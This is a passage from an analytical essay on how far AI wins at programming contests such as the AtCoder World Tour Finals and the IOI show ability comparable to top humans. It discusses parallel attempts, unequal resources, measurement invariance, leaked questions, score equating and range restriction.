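Direct competition is the strongest evidence of where an AI system stands among the most able people. The organisers have already found the top of the field, so there is no need to extrapolate from a sample. Everyone attempts the same problems on the same day, which also avoids having to convert a score into a rating. A dozen well-chosen opponents can be a harder test than 26,000 random ones, the number needed to support a top-ten claim in a field of 100,000.

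For its 2026 World Tour Finals in Tokyo, AtCoder invited twelve people to each of two divisions based on their contest results in 2025. The finalists in each division may not be exactly the twelve best in the world, because some strong programmers skip the qualifying contests or have stopped competing. (Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion, appeared on the 2026 livestream as an OpenAI employee.) But a random sample of programmers would probably include nobody as good as even the weakest finalist.

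### The results

In AtCoder's heuristic division, contestants compete for the best score by writing programs for an optimisation problem, such as planning delivery routes, where finding the perfect answer would take far too long. In the algorithm division, each problem has a correct answer that the program must find within a time limit.

OpenAI entered a model in the heuristic final in 2025. The model led for most of the ten hours but finished second to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho. heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) gives Dębiak's score as about 1.81 trillion points and the model's as about 1.65 trillion, a lead of some 9.5 per cent.

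In 2026 OpenAI won exhibition matches in both the heuristic and algorithm divisions. The organisers had chosen a heuristic problem meant to favour people, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), but the system won easily. In the algorithm final it solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the runner-up scored 4,300. Given the points listed in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026), the runner-up must have solved problems A, B and D. The Decoder reports that no human solved C or E.

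| Contest | Human entrants | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder heuristic final, 2025 | 12 | 10 hours | OpenAI second, behind Dębiak |
| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, December 2025 | 804 | 4 hours | Sakana AI's agent first |
| AtCoder heuristic final, 2026 | 12 | 2 days | OpenAI first |
| AtCoder algorithm final, 2026 | 12 | 7 hours | OpenAI first, 8,300 points to 4,300 |
| International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), 2026 | nearly 400 | two 5-hour sessions | Nvidia 535.4, best human 498.27 |

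Ginsburg reported the IOI result, which came from a system built at the chipmaker Nvidia. The human champion, Xu Qiwen, attends Nanjing Foreign Language School, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026).

The December 2025 contest was an ordinary AtCoder round, not a final. Entrants had to plan apple production using machines that make apples, machines that make those machines, and so on. The winner was ALE-Agent, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI that uses several language models to write and improve programs. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to be difficult for language models.

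### What one win shows

If a system and twelve finalists are all equally good, the system has a one in thirteen chance of coming first and a two in thirteen chance, or about 15 per cent, of coming first or second. OpenAI's second place in 2025 was therefore good evidence that its model belonged among the finalists, but weak evidence that it was better than most of them.

Repeated wins are more informative than a single win. By the convention used earlier for perfect scores, one win rules out only a chance of winning below 5 per cent, while *n* wins in a row in similar contests rule out any chance below 0.05^(1/*n*). This limit is 22 per cent for two wins and 55 per cent for five, so it takes five straight wins to establish that a system is more likely than not to win the next contest.

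These figures use only the rank, but the margin can add a great deal of evidence, as it did in the 2026 algorithm final. If thirteen equally good competitors, one of them an AI system, attempt a problem and exactly one solves it, the chance that the AI system is the solver is one in thirteen. OpenAI's system was the only solver of two problems, C and E. If success on one is unrelated to success on the other, the chance of that is one in 169, or 0.6 per cent, so it is hard to believe that the system was merely equal to the finalists that day.

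The system again got a perfect score, so the points alone don't show how much harder the problems could have been before the system failed to solve one. The timing gives some idea. Minaiev said that the system had usually solved everything from earlier competitions in under an hour, but this time it needed about three hours for D and longer for E. These problems were evidently much closer to its limit.

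Margins in the heuristic division are harder to interpret because a point has no fixed relation to skill. To judge Dębiak's 9.5 per cent margin, we would need to know how far apart two equally good programmers typically finish on that problem. Dębiak described the gap in the 2026 final more intuitively, guessing that people would need at least a few more days of work to match the system's score.

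Nvidia's lead at the IOI was 37 points out of 600. After the contest, the team ran a more general version of its system five times on the same problems. The scores averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so at least one run scored below the best human's 498.27. The range of five results from a normal distribution is on average 2.3 times the SD, which suggests an SD of about 22 points. On that estimate, roughly six runs in seven would beat the top human score.

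Luck also affected Xu's score. The champion described a disappointing first day and a recovery on the second, and might have scored quite differently on two other days.

Running a system again on the same problems shows how much its score varies by chance, but measuring the effect of the organisers' choice of problems requires other contests. An earlier version of Nvidia's system solved an average of 9.6 of the 12 problems from the 2025 ICPC finals. The fourth-placed human team had solved nine and the best had solved eleven. Changes to the system may explain part of the difference from the IOI result, and the scoring may explain another part. The IOI awards partial credit, which gives the system feedback on how close it is, while the ICPC reports only success or failure.

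ALE-Agent's record shows how misleading a single victory can be. It finished 21st in a field of about 1,000 in May 2025, according to Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*. The December win was its first, and even counting that win, its calculated rating was 2592, which would rank 66th among active users. *ALE-Bench*, by Sakana AI and AtCoder, recommends judging AI systems by their average performance over many contests.

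Developers rarely enter the same system twice, so a run of wins by one system is hard to collect. OpenAI's entry in the IOI was at the 49th percentile in 2024 and placed sixth in 2025, behind five of the 330 human contestants. Minaiev said of the 2026 AtCoder finals that OpenAI could not have solved most of the algorithm problems six months earlier. Results like these are strong evidence that AI systems are improving, but each system has only one or two results.

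### Were the terms comparable?

A high score places an AI system among the leaders of a field only if it also competed on comparable terms. Organisers can fairly easily give everyone the same problems, time limit and submission rules. At the 2025 heuristic final, everyone used identical hardware from AtCoder and had to wait five minutes between submissions, which allows at most 120 in ten hours. Presumably this hardware was only for writing and testing programs, since a large model doesn't run on a contestant's computer.

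Nvidia kept to the IOI's limits, including at most 50 submissions per problem and one per minute. It ran the system before the problems became public, so the model could not have memorised solutions. But the IOI did not supervise the run or include it in the official results. AtCoder's exhibitions are better evidence in this respect because they were part of the finals, which OpenAI sponsored.

The value of extra submissions depends on the scoring. The IOI adds up a contestant's best result on each part of a problem, so a further submission can raise the score but not lower it. According to the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), the heuristic final counts only the last valid submission and tests it on fresh inputs. A contestant therefore gains little from submitting many programs in the hope that one scores well by luck.

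At the ICPC, each wrong submission adds 20 minutes to a team's penalty time if the team later solves that problem. OpenAI's system solved the hardest problem of the 2025 finals on its ninth submission, according to a company statement quoted by VentureBeat, so its eight wrong submissions would have added 160 minutes. This didn't affect its position, because penalties only break ties and no human team matched the system in solving all twelve problems.

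Humans and AI systems given equal time can do unequal amounts of work. During its four-hour contest, ALE-Agent made 4,773 calls to language models, about 20 a minute. Nvidia used up to 760 of its most advanced processors at once, while an ICPC team consists of three people sharing one computer. People also get tired. Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) reports that Dębiak was "completely exhausted" after the 2025 final.

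Time limits can also lower AI systems' scores. At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, another Nvidia system scored 30 out of 42. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that the system produced a new solution to the sixth problem only after the cutoff.

ALE-Agent also competed under different rules from its opponents. Until August 2026, AtCoder let people in its heuristic contests use generative AI for ideas and code, but barred them from having it repeatedly and automatically improve a solution based on the results. ALE-Agent works this way and competed by special permission. Some of the 804 people it beat may therefore have used AI, but they were not allowed to use ALE-Agent's method.

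### Many attempts at once

A machine's main advantage within a fixed time is that it can make many attempts in parallel. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If an AI system has a 20 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has an 89 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once in ten attempts. A person with the same 20 per cent chance and time for only one attempt would appear far less able, though each of the system's attempts is no better than the person's.

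For each IOI problem, Nvidia's system could generate up to 200 candidate programs in each of four rounds and 1,000 in a fifth, or 1,800 in all. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being correct, at least one would be correct 83 per cent of the time. But the system could submit only 50 of them, and 50 chosen at random would include a correct one just 5 per cent of the time. A system's result therefore depends heavily on how well it picks out its best attempts. In the last round, Nvidia's system picked them by running every candidate on 100 test inputs it had generated itself and ranking the results.

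The formula overstates the benefit of repeated attempts when attempts tend to fail together. Suppose a model has a 40 per cent chance per attempt on half the problems and no chance on the rest. Its average success rate is still 20 per cent, but ten attempts at each problem will solve only about half of them, not the 89 per cent that the formula gives.

In real results, extra attempts raise scores, but the gains have limits. On the 2025 IOI problems, the general version of Nvidia's larger model scored 304 with a single attempt and 505 when credited with the best of 200 on each part of each problem. If it had been similarly likely to solve every part, 200 attempts would have earned nearly all 600 points. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), on a much smaller Nvidia model, reports 439.28 on the same problems within 2,000 generated answers and 507.66 within 5,000. The smaller budget put the model less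 than a point above the gold-medal threshold, and the larger one put it comfortably above.

Because attempts are so valuable, a team can benefit from making more of them even if each is less likely to succeed. Before the 2026 contest, Nvidia compressed its model so that it generated text 3.7 times as fast. The team accepted a drop in the model's single-attempt score on the 2025 problems, from 59.4 to 52.8 per cent, in order to fit more attempts into the time available.

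### The system or its budget

One view is that the competitor is the whole system, including its processors and its thousands of attempts. Contests rank entrants by their results, without deducting points for advantages such as better teachers. People also try many ideas in their heads and discard most of them, so counting a person's submission as one attempt and a machine's as 1,800 is misleading. Running in parallel is an ability of the software, and customers who can afford it benefit from it. Nochide thought that people still analysed the apple problem more accurately than ALE-Agent, but called the agent's combination of a huge number of trials and a language model's reasoning an advantage humans do not have.

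The opposing view is that a rank means little unless resources match, because otherwise it partly measures spending. In *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026), AtCoder worried that human contestants with more expensive AI subscriptions could get better models, longer reasoning and more trials. It banned most uses of AI in its shorter heuristic contests and is considering an official AI service with the same spending limit for everyone. Ginsburg likewise describes the IOI result as a comparison of systems under equal time and submission limits, not equal resources.

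The 2026 algorithm final offers a partial test of this objection. Even if we credit the twelve finalists jointly with every problem that any of them solved, they get only A, B and D, for 4,300 points, and do not match the system. The test is only partial because a machine can make far more than twelve attempts, and the finalists could not share ideas as a team would.

It is also unclear which resource to match. The contests gave both sides equal time. ALE-Agent cost about $1,300 for four hours, or $325 an hour, near what a specialist consultant might charge. People would win easily if energy were matched, since 760 such processors draw roughly a megawatt and a human brain about 20 watts. A ranking at equal cost would also change whenever computing became cheaper, even if neither the people nor the model had improved.

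The right comparison depends on the claim. Equal problems and equal time are enough to show that none of the twelve finalists could beat OpenAI's system in a seven-hour contest. They are not enough to show that a model reasons better than those people, because many attempts can make up for weak reasoning in each one. With a single attempt, the compressed model that Nvidia used at the 2026 IOI would have scored about 317 points on the previous year's problems, more than 120 short of a gold medal. Yet the system built around it outscored every human contestant.

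## Whether a score means the same for a machine as for a person

Examiners use a person's test score to predict how they will do on other questions. The prediction usually works because the ability that helped on the test helps elsewhere too. An AI system can earn the same score under the same conditions yet perform very differently on the next test.

A test might have 20 questions on knowledge and 20 that require reasoning about something unfamiliar. A person who scores 30 typically gets about 15 right in each half. An AI system could reach the same score, and so the same percentile, by getting all 20 knowledge questions but only 10 reasoning questions right. On a new test of similar reasoning questions, we would expect the person to get about 75 per cent and the system about 50 per cent. On a new knowledge test, we would expect about 75 per cent again for the person and close to 100 per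 cent for the system. The percentile is a good guide to the system's performance only on tests with the same mix of questions.

The split itself is a warning sign. If all 40 questions are equally hard for a person who gets 30 right, the chance that all ten mistakes fall in the reasoning half is about one in 4,600.

Real systems have had similarly uneven profiles. *LiveCodeBench Pro* found that the models of early 2025 did well on Codeforces problems that call for standard techniques and data structures. Most models' ratings fell below 1500 on game theory and other problems that require an insight specific to each one. People's ratings varied less across topics.

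Newer models have few weaknesses left on ordinary programming problems. *PerfArena* (2026) tested models on problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. GPT-6 Astra solved 100 per cent of the easy and medium problems and 99 per cent of the hard ones. Smaller models are still uneven. GPT-5.4 mini solved 73 per cent of the hard problems but only 24 per cent of the hard number theory problems, of which there were just three.

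### Measurement invariance

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, build their case on a condition called measurement invariance, which the psychometrician William Meredith defined in 1993:

*F*(*X* | *ξ*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ*).

Here *X* stands for the answers, *ξ* for the latent ability, *g* for the group and *F* for the distribution. The equation means that test-takers of equal ability have the same distribution of scores regardless of group. The groups can still differ in ability. An algebra test can be invariant even if mathematicians outscore teenagers, as long as a mathematician and a teenager of equal ability have the same chance of each score.

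To test this condition, researchers need a model of how ability produces answers. The usual one is

*Xᵢ* = *αᵢ* + *λᵢξ* + *εᵢ*,

where *Xᵢ* is the score on question *i*. The intercept *αᵢ* is the expected score of someone whose ability is zero on the chosen scale, and the loading *λᵢ* is the amount by which the score rises with each unit of ability. The last term, *εᵢ*, covers everything else, including luck. Invariance has four levels, each of which adds a requirement to the one before.

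| Level | What must be the same in both groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions reflect which abilities | The general structure of the abilities |
| Metric | Also the loadings, *λ* | Differences in ability within each group, and how ability relates to other things |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts, *α* | The groups' average abilities |
| Strict | Also the variance of the error, *ε* | Individual scores, with equal precision in both groups |

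Placing an AI system in a human ranking requires at least scalar invariance. Suppose the loadings match but the intercept of each of 40 questions is 0.1 higher for AI systems. A system would then score four points more than a person of equal ability. Researchers could correctly judge one system more able than another but still overrate both against people. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) treats direct comparisons between groups as uninterpretable until researchers have shown scalar invariance, or its equivalent for rating-scale questions.

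Invariance can also fail on a single question. A question has differential item functioning (DIF) if test-takers of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) describes a common check, which is to predict the answers to a question from each person's estimated ability and group. If including the group improves the prediction over using ability alone, the question has DIF.

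*Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) found a large difference of this kind when a language model filled in a questionnaire in the role of various people. Two questions about malware were 1.8 logits harder for the model, relative to the other questions, than for real respondents. A logit is a unit of log-odds, and a shift of 1.8 logits divides the odds by about six, which on a yes-or-no question would turn a 50 per cent chance into 14 per cent.

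A good question can have differential item functioning (DIF). *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025) studied 42,180 questions for American school tests in English and mathematics. Many of the words it linked to DIF came from minor topics that the test designers had included on purpose.

DIF also depends on which questions we use to estimate ability. If we judge the system in the opening example by its total score, it does better than expected on knowledge questions and worse than expected on reasoning questions. If we judge it by the reasoning half alone, it has modest ability and an unexplained advantage on every knowledge question. If we judge it by the knowledge half, it is outstanding, and every reasoning question is biased against it. The system's answers are the same in all three cases, so we cannot tell from the data which description is right without deciding what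 the test is supposed to measure.

### Leaked questions

A question can show extreme DIF if it appeared with its answer in a system's training data. A system that has memorised the answer will get it right regardless of ability, while an equally able person who has never seen the question may get it wrong.

If a system would solve a share *p* of unseen questions and has memorised a share *s* of the test, its expected score is

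*p* + *s*(1 − *p*).

If a system has memorised a fifth of the answers, a score that would have been 50 per cent becomes 60, and one that would have been 90 becomes 92. Strong systems gain fewer points from leaked answers, but even two points can move them many ranks near the top.

People also benefit from leaks, since candidates who practise on past papers may recognise a question. The norms already reflect some of this benefit if the norm sample had the same opportunity, but few people could memorise every past paper on the internet.

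Researchers can estimate how much leaked questions raise a system's score by comparing its results on old and new questions that people find equally hard. A drop on the new questions suggests that the old ones had leaked. If the two sets are not matched for difficulty, a drop could also mean that the new questions are harder. o3's lower IQ score on an unpublished test is ambiguous for this reason.

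Sühr and colleagues recommend tests designed specifically for AI, but note that leaked questions would inflate scores on those tests too unless the designers controlled for leaks. Contests with new problems, such as the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), largely avoid this form of differential item functioning (DIF).

### The argument against using human tests

The argument of Sühr and colleagues, which they first published in 2025, has four premises:

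1. A psychological or educational test is a measuring instrument that its designers calibrated on a particular human population.
2. An AI system does not come from that population, so the calibration may not hold for it.
3. The trait itself may not carry over, because psychologists derived it from patterns in human behaviour, which depend on having a body and a social life.
4. Comparing scores across populations requires measurement invariance, which nobody can take for granted between people and AI systems.

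They conclude that an AI system's score on a human test does not measure the human trait unless researchers validate the test again for AI. They compare the mistake to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm and concluding from a reading of zero that the robot has died.

The first premise is hard to dispute for percentiles and IQ scores, which have no meaning without a norm sample, but it matters less for a raw count of solved problems. The second shows only that the calibration might fail, since a test designed for one country often works reasonably well in another. The third is more convincing for anxiety, which involves feelings that a language model may not have, than for mathematical ability, since a proof is correct regardless of who wrote it. The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise, which Sühr and colleagues support with an experiment.

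GPT-4 took a standard personality questionnaire, the Big Five Inventory-2, 100 times. The questionnaire's statement "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" is meant to measure open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60. In GPT-4's answers the loading was 0.25, about the same as the statement's loading on neuroticism (0.24). Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in answers that the trait accounts for. For open-mindedness, this was 36 per cent in people and 6 per cent in GPT-4.

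Similar average scores would not have been good evidence that the questionnaire works for AI. Such questionnaires include reverse-worded statements, for which agreement counts against the trait. A model that chose "agree a little" for every statement would score 4 out of 5 on ordinary statements and 2 on reversed ones. With equal numbers of each, its average would be 3, which is within the range of human averages on the five traits (2.89 to 3.66).

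Other studies of personality tests have found similar results. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024) tested whether answers to another questionnaire showed the expected groups of related questions. With a few exceptions, people's answers did, but those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not, which is a configural failure, the most basic kind. One group in the models' answers consisted almost entirely of reverse-worded questions. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine newer models seven questionnaires and got no valid answer to 13 per cent of the questions. Each model's answers were stable enough to identify it, but Shao and colleagues do not interpret them as human personality traits.

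This is good evidence that personality scores mean something different for language models, but weaker evidence about tests of ability. A model can produce a plausible personality profile by agreeing with everything, but a habit like that would not earn a high score in mathematics. The GPT-4 experiment also treats one model's repeated answers as if they came from different individuals, so its loading describes random variation within one system, while the human loading describes differences between people. If one person took the questionnaire 100 times, those answers might not show the usual structure either. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is open to dispute. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier study with the same lead author, also had models answer as various invented people and again found no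 invariance.

*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) objects that invariance often fails between human cultures too, and calls testing for it in language models "trivial and irrelevant". The first point is true, but it casts doubt on some comparisons between cultures without supporting comparisons between people and machines. It does suggest that perfect invariance is too strict a standard, since few comparisons of any kind would meet it.

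### Are the same questions hard for both?

If an ability test works the same way for people and AI systems, questions that are hard for people should also be hard for AI. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave 21 language models questions of known difficulty for students. They used an item response model to estimate how hard each question was for the language models, then compared the two difficulty rankings using a rank correlation, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

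| Test | Questions | Rank correlation | Share of the hardest third for people that over 90% of models solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | 667 | 0.13 | 70% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.31 | 22% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 26% |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.39 | 32% |

The models' high scores explain only part of the disagreement. They averaged 89 per cent on the medical questions, so their results show little difference in difficulty between questions. But if each question were as hard for the models as for people, and difficulties varied by about 1 logit, 21 models with that average would still produce a correlation of roughly 0.75.

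The disagreement is also one-sided, in that many questions people found hard were easy for the models, but the reverse was rare. Li and colleagues looked at the third of questions that people found easiest and counted those that fewer than half of the models solved. There were none in the medical exam and at most 1.3 per cent in any of the tests.

Other studies show that whether models and people find the same questions hard depends heavily on the subject. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) compared the share of students who answered each question correctly with the probability that each of 18 models gave to the correct answer. The highest correlations, 0.32 to 0.56, were for an intermediate English reading test. On some history questions for American fourth-graders, the correlation was negative, so models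 tended to give the correct answer a higher probability on questions the children found harder.

The match was much better for algebra. *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation* (Liu, Bhandari and Pardos, 2024) estimated the difficulty of college algebra questions from GPT-3.5's answers. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that these estimates had a rank correlation of 0.87 with human difficulty, but a typical error of 1.9 units on a scale where the questions ranged only from −2 to 2. The estimates put the questions in nearly the right order but got their difficulty levels quite wrong. The order is enough for choosing which questions to teach first, but placing a model among people requires accurate levels.

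Models are not especially good at judging how hard questions are for people either. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) asked models to label 1,443 college-admission questions as easy, medium or hard, and GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate the difficulty. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) found the same tendency in ten models on questions from Brazil's national school exam. This is a problem for scales like that of Romero and colleagues, which rely on models to estimate how many people could answer a question.

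### Evidence for partial invariance

How difficult people find a task predicts AI performance much better when the tasks range from very short to very long. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the research organisation METR, found that AI success rates fell steadily as tasks took people longer. The trend accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in success between tasks (*R*² = 0.80). Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks from models' results alone and found that it was about as closely related to human time (*R*² = 0.81). For a set of computer security challenges, the *R*² was only 0.45.

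In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) studied 50 problems from the site, which combines mathematics and programming. They measured difficulty by the times of the five fastest people. For each of 22 AI configurations, they sorted the problems it had attempted into six groups by human time and fitted a curve to the groups' average success rates. The median *R*² across configurations was 0.92. GPT-5.4, the strongest model they tested, had about an even chance of solving problems that took those people around four hours.

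These results are hard to explain if human and machine difficulty have nothing in common. But the *R*² of 0.92 describes averages over groups of problems, and averaging hides the differences between individual questions where DIF would appear. METR's tasks also range from single steps to projects of many hours, which makes a broad trend easier to find than among exam questions that all take a minute or two. Human difficulty can therefore predict model performance across tasks of very different difficulty and still be a poor guide to which of two similar questions a model will fail.

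The strength of the relation between task length and success may differ too. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that in METR's data people succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours. If their risk of failure per hour were constant, their success rate should fall to about 6 per cent at 12 hours, but it was still above 20 per cent. A constant risk fits many AI systems quite well. If task length affects people and AI differently, metric invariance fails. However, the human curve combines people of different abilities. The most reliable people account for most of the successes on long tasks, so the group's success rate falls more slowly than a typical member's would.

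Another reply to Sühr and colleagues is that some claims don't require a latent ability. OpenAI's system beat twelve finalists at AtCoder's algorithm contest in 2026, and this would be true even if the system and the finalists had no ability in common. Someone who needs those five problems solved, or very similar ones, can rely on the result without a theory of intelligence. Sühr and colleagues accept much of this, since they regard benchmarks as a useful way to compare models and track progress. Their objection applies when someone treats the win as a measurement of reasoning ability and uses it to predict success at something else.

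### One system or a population of models

Researchers cannot test invariance on a single AI system, however many questions it answers. In the factor model, a question's loading is the covariance between its score and ability, divided by the variance of ability. A single system has only one level of ability, so the covariance and the variance are both zero and the loading is undefined.

Results from one system can still be evidence against invariance. The 20–10 split in the opening example would be very unlikely if the human model applied to the system. An even split would fit the human model, but it would also fit many other models, so it would not establish invariance.

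Running the same system repeatedly adds little information. *Performance of ChatGPT on the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics* (2023) found that ChatGPT got some physics questions right almost every time and others wrong almost every time, and that its total scores varied much less than students' did. In the GPT-4 personality experiment, 18 of the 60 questions got the same answer in all 100 runs, so Sühr and colleagues had to drop them from the analysis. Changing the system is more promising, because developers can train versions with more or less of some skill and check whether scores on the questions meant to measure it change as expected.

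The alternative is to treat many models as a population, as Li and colleagues did with 21 models. Researchers can then estimate loadings and difficulties, but this approach relies on several assumptions.

One assumption is that the models are a reasonable sample of some definable population. Sühr and colleagues mention a public leaderboard with about 4,500 models, many of which derive from a few originals. Twenty versions of one model provide much less information than twenty unrelated models, because they share most of their strengths and gaps. In METR's data, the average correlation between two models' success across tasks was about 0.73. Some of this is because certain tasks are harder for everyone, but shared training data and methods probably contribute too.

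Another assumption is that models differ in the same ability as people do. Models also differ in size, training data and the amount of computing used to train them. Sühr and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a test of general knowledge with 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. Extra training in law could raise a model's average considerably, but few people would say it had made the model more intelligent.

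A result that holds for a population of models may not hold for the system being ranked, which is often newer and stronger than every model in the sample. The *BRIDGE* estimates were stable when Liu and colleagues removed half of the results at random. This suggests that the estimates are robust to missing data, but random removal leaves every family of models in the sample, so it does not show that they would hold for a new kind of system.

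### Can human and AI scores be equated?

Testing organisations that use different versions of an exam in different years equate them by finding a conversion that makes the scores interchangeable. Measurement specialists usually list five conditions for this: the same construct, equal reliability, symmetry, equity and population invariance. A developer who places an AI system in a human ranking needs a similar conversion, because the system and the people often take different versions of the test, such as past Codeforces problems for Deep Think and live contests for people.

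The first condition is that both versions measure the same ability. Past and live Codeforces problems are the same kind, but a live contest also tests speed and composure. As the 20–10 example shows, even identical questions can test different abilities in a person and a machine.

Equal reliability is the easiest condition to come close to meeting, because a developer can run a system on more problems until its score is as precise as a person's. But reliability also depends on how much ability varies within a group, so the standard error is a better measure of precision for a single system.

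Symmetry means that converting a score from one version to the other and back returns the original score. The formula behind ratings such as Deep Think's can meet this condition, because each number of solved problems corresponds to one rating. Statistical predictions do not meet it. *BRIDGE*, for example, predicts human time from model difficulty with an *R*² of 0.81. If we then predicted difficulty from those predicted times, each task's difficulty would end up 19 per cent closer to the average than it started.

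Equity means that a test-taker has no reason to prefer one version of a test over another. AI developers often have such a reason. They would rather have hundreds of attempts than one, questions that may have leaked than new ones, and a version that ignores typing time than a live contest.

Population invariance means the same conversion between two versions of a test works for every group. Suppose the designers of the 40-question test write a second version with 10 knowledge questions and 30 reasoning questions, each as hard as before. The person who got 15 right in each half should score 30 again, so for such people a 30 on one version converts to a 30 on the other. The AI system should get all 10 knowledge questions right but only 15 of the reasoning questions, for a total of 25. The human conversion would overstate its score by five points. If the designers reported the two kinds of question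 separately, the system's results of 100 and 50 per cent would carry over to the new version.

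## Whether a top test score predicts top work

The fifth premise is that the same ability produces a high score and makes someone a leader of the field. Suppose contest ratings and research quality had a correlation of 0.6 among people. Better contestants would usually be better researchers, with plenty of exceptions. That correlation would not be enough to support the premise, which concerns the very top of both scales, where a correlation estimated from everyone can be misleading.

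### Correlations within a selected group

Height helps in basketball, but it doesn't predict well which professionals are best, partly because nearly all are tall. Statisticians call this range restriction, which means that a correlation changes, and usually weakens, when researchers compute it only among people selected for high or low scores.

To calculate the size of the effect, put test scores and quality of work on scales with an average of zero and an SD of 1, and let *r* be their correlation in the whole population. The best straight-line prediction of someone's work is *r* times their score, and the errors in that prediction have a variance of 1 − *r*². Now suppose an employer hires only people with high scores, and that their scores have a smaller SD, *u*. Their predicted work has an SD of *ru*, but the errors are as large as before. The correlation among the people hired is therefore

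*r*′ = *ru* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

In the top 1 per cent of a normal distribution, *u* is about 0.31, so a correlation of 0.6 falls to about 0.23. The score then accounts for 5 per cent of the variation in work, compared with 36 per cent in the whole population.

| Correlation in the whole population | Among the top 10% on the test | Among the top 1% | Among the top 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
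| 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

Ability still matters among the selected people, since one extra SD on the test predicts work that is *r* SDs better, as it does for everyone else. The correlation in the last column is low because these people differ less from one another on the test, while everything else that affects their work varies as much as ever.

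An employer can also run the formula backwards, to estimate the correlation among all applicants from the one among the staff:

*r* = *r*′ ÷ √(*u*² + *r*′²(1 − *u*²)).

This correction is valid if the employer chose people by the test score itself. If it chose them by interview, the formula does not apply, because the interview may also have selected for qualities that affect the work directly. The corrected figure also applies only to the whole population. Someone predicting which of two elite contestants will be the better researcher needs the uncorrected 0.23.

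The correction also magnifies sampling error. With 100 people from the top 1 per cent, a correlation of 0.23 has a standard error of nearly 0.1. The range within two standard errors is about 0.04 to 0.42, which the correction widens to roughly 0.1 to 0.8.

Both directions of the calculation assume a straight-line relationship and errors with the same spread at every score. These assumptions are weakest in the tail. A test with a ceiling gives nearly the same score to people whose work differs greatly, which flattens the line. If the value of a project is the product of the quality of each stage, as in the five-stage example earlier, output curves upwards with skill and varies more among the most skilled. Researchers can seldom check the assumptions in the tail, because a random sample of 1,000 people contains only about ten from the top 1 per cent.

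### Why the best scorer is seldom the best worker

Even without selection, most of the people at the top of one measure are not at the top of another. Lewis (2014), in *Why the tails come apart*, observes that the players with the fastest recorded tennis serves are not the best players of their time, although a fast serve helps. This pattern appears even when an excess of the helpful trait does no harm.

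Lewis gives a simplified example in which wealth depends equally on two unrelated traits, intelligence and conscientiousness. People 4 SD above average in intelligence are so rare that they will probably be unremarkable in conscientiousness. For every ten of them, there are more than 400 people above 3 SD in intelligence, and about ten of those will also be more than 2 SD above average in conscientiousness. Those ten will usually be richer than the ten most intelligent people.

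The same thing happens with a test and a job. At a correlation of 0.6, someone 4 SD above average on the test has an expected level of 2.4 SD on the job. About one person in 31,600 scores that high on the test, but one in 120 works at that level. (Lewis describes a case where 4 SD on one measure predicts 2 SD on the other as an *R*² of 0.5, but this is the result for a correlation of 0.5, which is an *R*² of 0.25.)

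Actual job performance varies widely around that expectation. If both measures follow a normal distribution, the errors have an SD of 0.8, so this person has a slightly better than even chance of being in the top 1 per cent at work and a 2.3 per cent chance of being at 4 SD or above, about 700 times a random person's chance. A recruiter who knows only the test scores should still choose the highest scorer, as Lewis points out. But among 100,000 people, the highest scorer has only about a 2 per cent chance of also being the best at the job.

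Correcting for range restriction doesn't remove this divergence, which is present even in the full population, where the correlation is at its full strength. A third effect can reverse the correlation. A commenter on Lewis's essay notes that students at any one college tend to have similar total scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, so those with higher mathematics scores have lower verbal scores, even though the two scores rise together in the population. Similarly, a company that hires people for either their contest results or their research record could find that its contest champions are its weaker researchers, even if contest skill helps with research.

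### Differences within the top 1 per cent

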